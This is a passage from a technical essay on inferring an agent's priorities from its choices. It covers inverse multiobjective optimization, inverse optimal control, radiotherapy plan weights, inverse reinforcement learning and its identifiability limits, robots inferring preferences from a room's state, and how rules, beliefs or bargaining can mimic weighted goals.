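| Weighted sum of scores | 0.57 |
| Weighted sum of the square roots of the scores | 0.61 |
| Product | 0.64 |
| Worst weighted shortfall from (10, 10) | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum of squared shortfalls from (10, 10) | 0.73 |

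The differences matter less than they may seem to, because a weight means something different under each rule. Except for the worst-shortfall rule, which has a kink at (8, 6), all the rules in the table give the same trade-off for small changes from that point. Under these other rules, an agent at (8, 6) would give up 0.03 points of A for slightly more than 0.04 points of B. So the observer has learned the trade-off rate at one point on the frontier, but has to assume a rule to know how far from that point the rate holds.

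For larger changes, the rules lead to different choices. If a world with scores (12, 1) became available, the agent with the weighted sum would prefer it, valuing it at 7.29 and (8, 6) at 7.14. The agent with the product would stay at (8, 6), which it values at 7.2, compared with 4.9 for the new world.

The choice of rule can also determine whether any weights fit. No weighted sum makes S the best of the five worlds, but the product does for any weight on A above 0 and up to 0.21. R is best for weights from 0.21 up to but not including 1, a range more than twice as wide as under the weighted sum.

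A small change in how we measure a goal can greatly change the weights we infer from an outcome. Bernreuther, Dellnitz and colleagues (2023), in *Multiobjective Optimization of Non-Smooth PDE-Constrained Problems*, give an example with two goals, each to be close to a different point. The undominated places are those on the straight line between the two points. Suppose an agent settles a quarter of the way from the first point to the second. If it minimises a weighted sum of squared distances, as in the example, its weight on the first point is 3/4. If it minimises a weighted sum of the distances themselves, its weight must be exactly 1/2, and every place on the line is equally good for it. An agent that settles at the first point must put all its weight there under the first rule, but may put any weight from 1/2 to 1 there under the second.

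### Which costs make a controller optimal?

Control engineers met the inverse problem in the 1960s. A controller, such as an aircraft's autopilot, measures how far something has strayed from where it should be and pushes it back. Stronger corrections reduce the error faster but take more effort, so engineers design controllers to minimise a weighted sum of the squared error and the squared effort over time. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear System Optimal?*, started with a given controller and asked which weighted sums it minimises.

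In the simplest case, the controller reduces an error x at a rate of kx. The error then decays exponentially, and the total penalty is proportional to q/k + rk, where q is the weight on error and r the weight on effort. This is lowest when k² = q/r, so a controller with k = 2 is optimal if error has four times the weight of effort. One observed behaviour therefore gives one ratio of weights, q/r, just as one smooth point on a frontier does.

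Some controllers reduce the error but are not optimal for any weights. Suppose the error would grow at a rate equal to its size if left uncorrected. Any k above 1 then reduces the error, but the ratio of weights that matches a given k is now q/r = k² − 2k, which is negative when k is between 1 and 2. A controller with k = 1.5 therefore works, but no agent that dislikes both error and effort would choose it. Kalman fully analysed the problem for linear controllers with one control variable and costs of this squared form, and found explicit conditions for a controller to be optimal.

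The answer changes if we allow more kinds of cost. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) let the cost include the product of the error and the correction, and showed that every linear system whose corrections depend only on its current state is then optimal for some cost. It is easy to find one for the controller with k = 1.5. If u is the rate of correction, with a minus sign when it reduces the error, the cost

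(u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3ux + 2.25x²

is zero whenever the controller does exactly what it does, and positive otherwise. But this cost only restates the controller's behaviour, so it is useless as an account of what the controller is for.

### Picking one answer from the weight set

In operations research, interest in the inverse problem came from the study of earthquakes. Geologists know when seismic waves arrive at their stations and assume the waves take the fastest path. From this they try to work out how long the waves take to cross each part of the ground.

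An earlier paper, *Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001), gave a general method for *linear programmes*, which are problems with linear costs and constraints. The method starts with a guess at the costs and an observed solution that may not be optimal for that guess, then finds the smallest change to the guess that makes the solution optimal. For a linear programme, the KKT conditions on the costs are linear. If we measure the total change by adding up the sizes of the changes to the individual costs, or by taking the largest, finding the smallest change is another linear programme. Such an inverse problem is therefore about as easy to solve as the original one.

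For the five worlds, if the observer guesses a weight of 0.5 on A and sees R, the method would keep the guess because it already fits. If the guess is 0.9, the method would change it to 2/3, the nearest weight that fits. But at exactly 2/3 the agent is indifferent between R and P, so R is not a clear choice. The same problem arises whenever the guess lies outside the weight set, because the nearest weight in the set is then always one of its ends. Ahmadi and colleagues mention more recent methods that pick a central point of the weight set instead.

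Whether it matters which answer we pick depends on why we want one. Ahuja and Orlin describe a planner who sets road tolls so that drivers minimising their own costs take the routes that are best for traffic as a whole. Any tolls that achieve this will do, so the planner can reasonably choose the lowest. An observer trying to learn the agent's real weights can't choose them for convenience, because the agent already has its weights, and the smallest change that makes a guess fit the observation may not lead to them.

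### When the goals are unknown too

So far the observer has known the goals and looked only for the weights. If the observer may also add goals, every choice has an explanation. For example, suppose S scores 10 on a third goal, C, and the other worlds score 0. With equal weights on all three goals, S is worth 6.83 and no other world is worth more than 4.33. Adding a goal that favors T can explain a choice of T in the same way. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, a 2025 paper on detecting whether a group of drones is coordinating, notes more generally that some goals and weights always fit a single observation, and therefore calls the problem with one observation trivial.

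Gebken and Peitz (2019), in *Inverse multiobjective optimization*, try to infer the goals by restricting their form. They describe the agent's options by coordinates and assume that each goal is a sum of simple terms, such as x₁, x₁² and x₁x₂, with unknown coefficients. If we put these sums into the KKT conditions, each observed choice gives a set of linear equations for the coefficients. With two coordinates, two goals and terms up to the second degree, one observed choice gives two equations for ten unknown coefficients, so at least eight of them are free to vary. The method also requires knowing the weights behind each observed choice, which the observer has so far been trying to find.

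Observing more choices doesn't always determine an agent's goals. Gebken and Peitz took 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle, assigned weights to each and looked for two goals, with terms up to the third degree, that would make all the points satisfy the KKT conditions. They had 2,000 equations for 18 coefficients, but a family of solutions remained. For some solutions, the points that satisfied the conditions were exactly those on the circle. For another, neither goal depended on the first coordinate, and every point in an infinitely long strip satisfied the conditions.

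Another test started from noisy solutions to a problem with known goals. The best fit again ignored one coordinate, but a wider set of good fits included a close match to the true goals. Identifying that match required comparing the fits with the true goals, which an observer of a real agent can't do.

If all the weights are zero, meaning the agent values nothing, they also fit any observed world. Every world is then worth zero, and each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Zero weights also satisfy the equations for every point in Chan and Lee's example.

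The same problem arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where an observer watches an agent act over time and tries to infer its reward function, which gives a number to each situation the agent can be in. Any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal and treats the size of this set as a key issue. Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem, because even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour doesn't determine its reward function (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

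Ng and Russell's remedy is to prefer rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. In the five-world example, we could pick the weight that gives R the largest lead over its closest rival. That weight is 15/29, or about 0.52, where R is 1.34 points ahead of both P and S. This method rules out the possibility that the agent values nothing, since R would then have no lead. But it is a convention for choosing an answer, since agents don't tend to hold the weights that make their decisions easiest.

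A simpler way to exclude the case where every weight is zero is to require the weights to add up to 1, as we have done throughout. If the agent cares about at least one goal on the list, this only fixes the scale. But it also assumes that the agent does care about one, and a single choice is poor evidence for that. An agent that cares about neither A nor B, and picks one of the five worlds at random, brings about R 20% of the time. An agent with weights drawn from the uniform prior brings about R 30% of the time. If the observer thought the two kinds of agent equally likely beforehand, seeing R raises the probability that the agent cares about A or B from 50% to only 60%.

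## Observed worlds that fall short of the frontier

Suppose the observer sees T, with scores (5, 4), although the agent could have brought about R, with scores (7, 6). R is better on both goals, so no weights make T the best choice, and its weight set is empty.

This situation is common, and Chan and Lee list several reasons for it. Someone may have adjusted a solution after computing it, or found it by a rule of thumb. The observer may have measured the outcome inaccurately, or may be using a simpler model of the problem than the one the agent faced. In all these cases, the agent may still have had priorities that influenced the outcome. To recover them, the observer can look for the weights that make T least bad, or replace T with a frontier world and infer the weights from that world. The observer can also assume that the agent makes errors and find the weights that make T most probable.

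### The least bad weights

T is always worth two points less than R. When the weight on A is between 4/11 and 2/3, R is the best world, so T falls exactly two points short of the best available value. Outside that range P or Q is better than R, so T falls further short. T's shortfall is therefore smallest at the weights that make R best, so T looks like a failed attempt at R.

The answer changes if the observer measures the gap as a proportion. T reaches 69% of the best value at a weight of 4/11, 70% at 2/3, and less at any weight outside that range. By this measure, 2/3 is the single best-fitting weight.

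S also has a gap of at least half a point, although nothing dominates it. So a gap doesn't show that the agent made a mistake, because the agent may have chosen what it wanted using a rule that isn't a weighted sum.

### Moving the world to the frontier

Now suppose the agent divides ten hours between two projects, the frontier is the quarter circle, and the observer sees (5, 4). Many worlds on the frontier are better than (5, 4) on both goals, and each implies a different weight.

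| How the observer moves (5, 4) | Frontier world | Weight on A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise A only | (9.2, 4) | 0.70 |
| Raise both in proportion | (7.8, 6.2) | 0.56 |
| Raise both by the same number of points | (7.6, 6.6) | 0.54 |
| Raise B only | (5, 8.7) | 0.37 |

The right correction depends on what went wrong. Scores of (5, 4) take only 4.1 hours of work. If the agent was idle for the other 5.9 hours but divided its working time according to its priorities, the observer can find its weights by raising both scores in proportion. If it worked for all ten hours and then lost some of its results on B in an accident, the observer should raise only the score for B.

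Chan and Lee call an adjustment *trade-off preserving* if it changes all the goals consistently, either by the same proportion or by the same amount. More generally, the observer can set an exchange rate between the units of different goals. They prove that when the problem is convex, looking for such an adjustment is equivalent to looking for the least bad weights. Minimising the gap in points corresponds to moving every goal by the same amount, and minimising it as a proportion corresponds to moving every goal by the same proportion.

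This explains the two answers for T. Adding two points to each score gives R. Raising both scores by 43% gives (7.1, 5.7), which lies on the straight line between R and P, where the weight on A is 2/3.

Other adjustments can distort the trade-off. In a 2011 method by Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, the observer writes down the KKT conditions, allows a small error in each equation, and looks for the weights that make the errors smallest. Setting every weight to zero would eliminate the errors, so the observer rules that out by fixing one weight at 1. But smaller weights still tend to give smaller errors, so the method tends to push the other weights towards zero.

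Chan and Lee demonstrate this with the point (1.7, 1.3) from their circle example, which has costs of 13.25 and 9.65 and which only zero weights fit exactly. If the observer fixes the first weight at 1, the second comes out as 0, and the best point for those weights has costs of 7.24 and 11.91. Fixing the second weight instead gives the opposite result, with costs of 11.91 and 7.24. The inferred priorities therefore come from the observer's choice of which weight to fix.

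Adjusting the same point proportionally lowers both costs by 23% and gives weights of about 0.19 and 0.81. Adjusting it by equal amounts gives about 0.10 and 0.90. Both adjustments keep the direction of the trade-off, but the smaller weight is nearly twice as large under the proportional one, so the observer still has to choose between them.

### Radiotherapy plans

In radiotherapy for prostate cancer, for example, the planner has to give the tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it, and usually finds the weights for these goals by trial and error. If an observer could recover the weights from past plans, the clinic could use them to plan treatment for new patients.

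Chan, Craig and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Cancer Therapy*, infer weights from a single plan that need not be on the frontier. Their method takes a known set of linear candidate goals and finds the weights that make the plan least suboptimal. In the method's proportional form, the optimal plan for those weights differs from the observed plan by the same proportion on every goal with a positive weight. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, report that the inferred weights led to clinically acceptable treatments.

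Chan and Lee extended the method to curved goals and tested it on 24 plans that the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto had used to treat patients. They modelled five goals, each a penalty on radiation above a threshold in one region: the bladder, the rectum, the heads of the left and right thigh bones, and a ring of healthy tissue around the tumour. The thresholds were 30 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) for the thigh bones and 50 for the rest. Every part of the tumour had to receive between 78 and 81.9 gray. The clinic's own planning problem was more complicated and had more goals, so its plans were unlikely to be optimal for this simpler one.

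The table compares the trade-off-preserving method and the 2011 method for the first patient, with the bladder's weight fixed. The weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A penalty of 81% means the new plan's penalty is 81% of the original plan's.

| Region | Weight, 2011 method | Penalty compared with original | Weight, trade-offs preserved | Penalty compared with original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
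| Bladder | 0.973 | 65% | 0.014 | 81% |
| Rectum | 0.004 | 100% | 0.935 | 81% |
| Left thigh bone | 0.000 | 114% | 0.002 | 81% |
| Right thigh bone | 0.000 | 67% | 0.000 | 81% |
| Ring of tissue | 0.023 | 93% | 0.049 | 81% |

The 2011 method produced a plan that spared the bladder but broke the hospital's rule that less than half of the rectum may receive more than 50 gray. When the weight of a different region was fixed each time, that region received between 0.865 and 0.997 of the total weight. The trade-off-preserving plan distributed radiation over the organs much more like the original plan did.

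The results for the other patients were similar. The variance of the five penalty ratios, averaged over the 24 patients, was 0.004 for the trade-off-preserving method and 0.938 for the 2011 method. The trade-off-preserving method took about half an hour per patient, compared with 23 seconds for the 2011 method. A linear approximation of it took 84 seconds and had a variance of 0.076. In three patients, the trade-off-preserving method gave at least one goal no weight and did not fully preserve the trade-offs. This can happen when the original plan does so badly on one goal that it can be improved on that goal without doing worse on the others.

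These results show that the weights can reproduce a plan, which is what the clinic needs, but they are weaker evidence of what the planner cared about. In the second patient's plan, 93% of the weight was on the bladder and 0.2% on the rectum, almost the reverse of the first. The planner's priorities may have differed between the two patients, but the penalties may also have had different ranges because the patients' bodies differed.

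### When the fit is too poor

The size of the remaining gap is a natural measure of fit. For three of the patients, the model could have lowered every penalty at once, by 19%, 20% and 29% respectively. Chan and Lee don't say how large the gap must be before the weights are meaningless.

We can't settle this with a percentage alone, because the percentage depends on where the scales start. If we add 100 to every score in the five-world example, T is still two points behind R, but it reaches 98% of the best value instead of 70%. It is fairer to compare T with the other worlds the agent could have brought about. At equal weights, T falls short of the best value by 2 points, while an agent that picked one of the five worlds at random would fall short by 1.25 points on average.

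T is never better than the average of the five worlds, and it equals that average only when A has all the weight. S does much better. At its best weight of 4/11, it falls short by 0.5 points, while the five worlds fall short by 1.05 on average.

A reasonable rule is to infer an agent's priorities only if the observed world, at its best-fitting weights, does better than a world picked at random. T does no better than random, so although the observer can still compute its best-fitting weights, there is no reason to think that the agent was pursuing A and B.

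The observer should also stop if the deviations have a pattern. Dong and Zeng imagine several people choosing points in a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2). They all want both coordinates to be small, but weigh them differently. The observed choices are spread evenly over the outer halves of the two edges that meet at (0, 0).

An observer who treats all these choices as noisy attempts at a single best point will take their average, (0.375, 0.375). This point is inside the triangle, so only zero weights fit it. If the observer insists on a point on the boundary, the closest is (0.5, 0.5), on the third edge. The only costs that make this point optimal are −1 and −1, so the observer will conclude that people want both coordinates to be large, which is the opposite of what everyone wanted. The warning sign is that nobody chose a point near (0.5, 0.5).

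### A model of errors

The observer can estimate how likely the agent was to choose T by mistake, instead of measuring how far T falls short. A common model gives each world a probability proportional to e^V, where V is its value and e is about 2.718. A world worth one point more than another is then 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and a world worth two points more is 7.4 times as likely. The agent usually chooses well, and small mistakes are more common than large ones. Such an agent is called *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann-rational*.

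At equal weights, the values of P, R, S, Q and T are 5, 6.5, 5.25, 5 and 4.5. The probability of T is

e^4.5 / (e^5 + e^6.5 + e^5.25 + e^5 + e^4.5) ≈ 0.072

R has a probability of 0.54. The same calculation for weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on A gives T probabilities of 0.016 and 0.030. If the observer thought these three weights equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule divides each probability by the sum of the three:

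| Weight on A | Probability beforehand | Probability of choosing T | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.072 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.030 | 0.25 |

Choosing T is a smaller mistake at equal weights than at the other two, so T is evidence for equal weights.

But this evidence depends entirely on the error model. If the agent always picks the best option, only the ratios between the weights matter. In this model their size matters too, because doubling both weights doubles every difference in value and makes the agent more precise. We can make this explicit by writing e^(βV), where β is the agent's precision.

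| Precision β | Afterwards: 0.2 | Afterwards: 0.5 | Afterwards: 0.8 | Probability of T at equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.072 |
| 3 | less than 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

With a precision of 3, the observer is 97% sure of equal weights, even though an agent with equal weights would make the observed choice only about once in 400 choices. The observer becomes more confident in the weights as the model gets worse at explaining T. One choice provides little evidence about β, so the observer has to assume it or estimate it from many choices.

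As with R, the agent may care about neither goal and pick a world at random. It would then bring about T 20% of the time, while a noisily rational agent with a precision of 1 does so at most 7.4% of the time, whatever its weights. If the observer starts with a 50% probability that the agent picks at random, and divides the rest equally among the three weights in the table, seeing T raises that probability to 84%. The figures of 0.13, 0.61 and 0.25 apply only if the agent wants A and B and makes the errors of a noisily rational agent.

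### Telling goals from errors

T has the lowest value of the five worlds when A and B are weighted equally. An agent would therefore choose T if it wanted as little as possible of A and B together, or if it wanted A and B equally but always did the worst thing for its own goals. We can't distinguish these two agents by their behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a *planner*, the rule that turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour. Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner can be a rule that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

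This remains true even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Seeing the agent in enough different environments can remove most of the uncertainty about its goals if the observer knows it is rational, but may not help otherwise.

An obvious answer is to prefer the simplest explanation, since a planner that always produces T seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any pair of a planner and a reward function that fits the behaviour can be used to generate that behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a short addition to a description of the behaviour is enough to produce each of these three explanations:

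- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces this behaviour.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and it succeeds perfectly.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and it fails perfectly.

All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of a person also has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account is more complex than the three trivial explanations, so a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations.

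The weaker part of their argument is the claim that realistic accounts are more complex. This is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and change their minds about it. Program length also depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a "reasonable" one. The stronger part is that reversing both the goals and the planner takes only a few extra symbols in any ordinary language. So even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't separate an agent that pursues its goals from one that has the opposite goals and always works against them.

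Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People often judge each other's goals and mistakes and agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for the smallest set that is enough. For example, the observer could assume that the agent usually does better by its own goals than it would by chance. This rules out the agent that always fails, but not the one that wants to do exactly what it does. The observer can rule that one out too by fixing the list of goals in advance.

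Another reply is to build a more realistic model of errors. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) model false beliefs and systematic biases. They infer these together with the agent's preferences from its movements in a simple grid. They found that a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. People who saw the same actions also gave a range of explanations, and the model captured that range. This is a good way to avoid mistaking a bias for a goal, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer has to decide in advance which biases are possible.

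### Possible pasts of a single state

A world can also fall short of the frontier because the agent hasn't had time to do more. If someone has put two apples in a basket and left others on the trees, she probably wants apples, even though a fuller basket would be better for her. What we can infer about her from the two apples depends on where she started and how long she has been picking.

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm. They were interested in household robots that receive incomplete instructions. If Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way, the robot may break the vase. But if Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still unbroken, she probably took care not to break it.

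The robot sees one state of the room and knows how actions change the room. It describes each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features.

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Work out how a noisily rational Alice with those weights would act at each moment.
3. Consider every sequence of actions that could have led to the observed state, and count each in proportion to its probability under the guess.
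4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that makes the observed state more probable.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. In the first tests, they told the robot where Alice had started. The robot combined its instructions with the weights it inferred, using a balance the researchers had tuned.

| Test | What the robot sees | What it infers | Result |
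| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase | An unbroken vase near Alice's route | Broken vases are bad | Walks around the vase |
| Toy train | An unbroken train moving on its track | A broken train is bad, and its position doesn't matter | Avoids the train |
| Apples | Two apples in a basket that was empty | Apples in baskets are good | Picks apples without instructions |
| Batteries | A running train and one battery fewer than before | A running train is good, and batteries are bad | Puts the other battery in the train |
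| Distant vase | An unbroken vase far from Alice's route | Almost nothing about vases | Breaks the vase |

The researchers compared the new algorithm with two simpler ways of avoiding damage. Unlike the new algorithm, neither could identify which changes Alice wanted. A robot that tried to keep every feature unchanged broke the toy train to stop it moving. A robot that avoided making states unreachable spared the vases and the train, but it didn't pick apples, and it let the train run out of power unless its instructions rewarded keeping the train running.

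Even in the successful tests, some of the weights were wrong. The robot inferred that Alice slightly liked carpets, because the likely routes to her door crossed them. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since using up a battery to run a train looks almost the same as wanting to get rid of it. These mistakes did no harm in the tests, but a robot with a different task could act on them.

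The method can't detect whether Alice cared about the distant vase, because she would never have gone near it and it would have stayed unbroken either way. But when the robot didn't know where she had started and considered every possible position, it avoided this vase too, since some of those positions would have given her a reason to walk through it.

The robot also needs a good estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes that she has taken only one or two steps, almost any goal fits. If it overestimates the time, it becomes more confident about what she avoids, because it thinks the vase has survived for longer. But it underestimates what she wants, because someone who cared much about apples would have picked more than two in a hundred steps.

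Shah and colleagues also point out that the algorithm would fail to infer that people want the air to contain oxygen, because people's actions didn't put it there.

Listing every possible past works only in very small worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the list with neural networks that start from the observed state and repeatedly predict the previous action and state. The algorithm then simulates forwards from that past, following its current estimate of the goals. If the simulation breaks a vase that is intact in the observed state, the algorithm lowers the reward for broken vases.

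They tested this on simulated robots, using states from a robot that had already learned a task. Each state included the position and speed of each joint. From a single state, the algorithm learned to make a two-legged "cheetah" balance on its front leg and move slowly forwards, though it sometimes fell over. Jumping was harder to learn because a single state showed only a cheetah in the air at high speed, which doesn't determine how it jumps. The algorithm needed 50 states to match the original fairly closely.

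A simpler method, which ignores the past and rewards the robot for staying similar to the observed state, sometimes did better than the full algorithm. For running backwards, it scored 12,443 from one state, compared with 5,730 for the full algorithm and 13,361 for a robot trained on the true reward. One state already seems to describe running well, so reconstructing the past added little. For balancing a pendulum, the simpler method scored 6 out of 1,000 from one state, compared with 303 for the full algorithm. On the balancing and jumping tasks, it produced nothing like the original behaviour.

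Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess doesn't show how clean he would like the room to be. They also note that the algorithm treats the observed state as the work of one agent, while a real room usually reflects the actions of several people who limit each other's options.

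## Other explanations of the same outcome: beliefs, limits and bargains

R is on the frontier, and a wide range of weights makes it the best of the five worlds, so an observer who sees it has no reason to suspect a mistake. But R can come about without anyone weighing A against B. In each of these cases, R is the choice:

- An agent has both goals and gives them equal weight.
- An agent wants only A, but has to obey a rule that B must be at least 6.
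- An agent wants only money. It doesn't know which of two states of the world holds and thinks them equally likely. A world's score on A is the money it brings in one state, and its score on B is the money it brings in the other.
- Alice, who wants only A, and Bob, who wants only B, have to agree on a world, and both get nothing if they fail. They settle on the world for which the product of their scores is greatest.

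| World | Scores (A, B) | Two goals, equal weights | Only A, with B at 6 or more | One goal, two equally likely states | Alice and Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 10, 0 | 5 | breaks the rule | 5 | 0 |
| R | 7, 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 42 |
| S | 3, 7.5 | 5.25 | 3 | 5.25 | 22.5 |
| Q | 0, 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| T | 5, 4 | 4.5 | breaks the rule | 4.5 | 20 |

The columns for the agent with two goals and the unsure agent are identical because the unsure agent's probabilities act as weights, as in the earlier bets on the weather. An observer who assumes a weighted sum will infer a weight on A between 4/11 and 2/3 in all four cases, but this range describes the priorities of only the agent with two goals.

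### Rules that look like weights

Without the rule, the agent that wants only A would bring about P. The rule excludes P and T, so the agent brings about R, which has the most A of the remaining worlds. It would do the same under any minimum on B above 0 and up to 6, so an observer who sees R can't tell what the minimum is, even if they know there is one.

On a smooth frontier, a rule can lead to exactly the same outcome as a weighting of the goals. Suppose the agent has ten hours to divide between the two projects, with the quarter circle as its frontier, and still has to keep B at 6 or more. It spends just enough time on B to reach 6 and the rest on A, which gives (8, 6). An agent that has no rule and weighs A and B in the ratio 4:3 also chooses (8, 6).

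The standard way to solve such a problem, the method of *Lagrange multipliers*, shows why. It replaces the rule with a price and maximises

A + λ(B − 6),

where λ, the multiplier, is just high enough for the best world to meet the minimum. The multiplier is also the rate at which the agent could gain A if someone relaxed the rule. At (8, 6), the quarter circle trades three units of A for four of B, so λ = 0.75. Since λ × 6 is a constant, the agent is in effect maximising A + 0.75B, which is the weighted sum with weights of 4 and 3. Every other minimum has its own equivalent weight. A minimum of 2 gives the same result as a weight of 0.83 on A, and a minimum of 9 the same as a weight of 0.33.

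Similarly, if a factory emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant and avoiding one more tonne would cost it €30, either a legal limit of 100 tonnes or a charge of €30 per tonne would explain its emissions.

A minimum on B can select any frontier world, including S, which no weights select. So choosing S is some evidence for a rule, while choosing R or (8, 6) is not evidence either way.

In the list of five worlds, the rule's effect on A depends on whether the minimum is relaxed or tightened. Relaxing it from 6 to 5 doesn't increase the agent's A, while tightening it from 6 to 7 lowers A by four points, because the agent has to move to S. R is the best world for A + λB at any λ from 0.5 to 1.75, and this range is the weight set of R in another form.

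An observer who knows about the rule can remove P and T from the feasible set. R is then the best remaining world for any weight on A from 4/11 to 1, a range that includes the agent's actual weight of 1.

The rule may also come from someone else. An employee who cares nothing about safety but obeys a safety regulation produces the same result as one who cares about it. The multiplier then measures how much A the employee gives up for the last point of B the regulation requires. It needn't measure how much the regulator values safety, since a regulator who set the minimum at 6 may not have known that the last point of B would reduce A by three quarters of a point.

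### A drug that is best in neither state

Even an agent with one goal and no rules may choose a compromise if it has to act without knowing the facts. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave a well-known example, which Feldman (2006) presents with numbers in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*. A doctor, Jill, can give her patient a safe drug that cures him with some uncomfortable side effects. She also has two other drugs, and she knows that one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but not which is which.

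| Treatment | Value if drug 1 is the cure | Value if drug 2 is the cure | Expected value at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug 1 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Drug 2 | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Safe drug | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| No treatment | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Jill prescribes the safe drug, although she is certain that a better one is on the shelf. An observer who later learns that drug 1 was the cure will see that Jill passed over the best option for the patient's health, and may look for a second goal, such as saving money or avoiding a lawsuit. But the patient's health was her only goal, and her choice was right given what she knew.

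Her choice also shows little about what she believed, because the safe drug has the highest expected value whenever the probability that drug 1 is the cure is between 12.5% and 87.5%.

Philosophers mostly use the case to ask what people ought to do. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, traces its structure to Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) and discusses an argument that Michael Zimmerman bases on it. Zimmerman says that a conscientious doctor never deliberately does what she believes is wrong. Jill is conscientious and gives the safe drug, knowing that it isn't the best one, so he argues that it can't be wrong to choose an option that isn't the best. He concludes that she ought to maximise expected value, which he puts at 40 for the safe drug and −25 for each of the others.

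Smith answers with a second doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. Harry can do nothing or try one of two treatments, and he has no idea of the probabilities. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing doesn't maximise expected value. But the worst result of doing nothing has a value of −30, while the treatments could leave the patient without the use of a hand, and their worst results have values of −110 and −160. Smith finds it credible that a conscientious doctor would do nothing. By Zimmerman's reasoning, maximising expected value would then be the wrong standard too, so Smith rejects that reasoning.

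The two doctors' cases show why an observer should not assume that an uncertain agent maximises expected value. Jill's choice is consistent with maximising expected value, but also with considering only the worst that could happen. Choosing R is ambiguous in the same way, because R is also best under the worst-shortfall rule. An extremely cautious agent with no view about which state is more likely would therefore choose it too.

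Feldman doubts that real doctors could calculate expected values. He found at least 24,000 prescription drugs on sale in the United States. Doctors can also combine drugs, so a real doctor in Jill's position has well over a million options, and nobody compares them all. An observer should therefore ask which options the agent considered, as well as which were available. An agent that weights its goals equally but overlooks R will bring about S, just as it would if R weren't available.

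### Separating beliefs from values

An observer who knows that an agent is choosing under uncertainty can infer the agent's probabilities from its choices only by making an assumption that those choices can't confirm.

Suppose a football fan gives his team one chance in three of winning and values money twice as much after a win, because he'll want to celebrate. He will be indifferent between a bet that pays €10 if his team wins and one that pays €10 if it loses, since the first is worth 1/3 × 2 to him and the second 2/3 × 1. Someone who knew only that he was indifferent might wrongly conclude that he thinks the two results equally likely.

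Decision theorists call the fan's values *state-dependent*, because what the money is worth to him depends on which state occurs. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that this is always possible. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent gives to state s, and u(x) the value it places on a payoff x. In the agent's expected value, state s contributes p(s)u(x). Now take any other probabilities q(s), none of them zero. Since

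p(s)u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)]u(x),

an agent with probabilities q and values [p(s)/q(s)]u(x) assigns the same expected value to every option and makes the same choices. The choices fix only the product of probability and value in each state.

Baccelli adapts a currency example that makes the problem look less contrived. Suppose a dollar will be worth either one euro or two, and a trader is indifferent between winning one euro in the first case and one euro in the second. An observer who assumes she values a euro equally in both cases concludes that she thinks the cases are equally likely. But a dollar buys twice as many euros in the second case, so she cares twice as much about winning a dollar there. An observer who watches her bet in dollars, and assumes she values a dollar equally in both cases, concludes that she gives the second case a probability of 2/3, which fits her bets just as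 well.

An agent that picked R could therefore have thought the two states equally likely and valued money equally in both, or it could have given one state a 10% chance and valued each unit of money there nine times as much. For each state, multiply its probability by the value of a unit of money there. The range from 4/11 to 2/3 limits the ratio between these two products, but the probability itself could be anything except 0 or 1.

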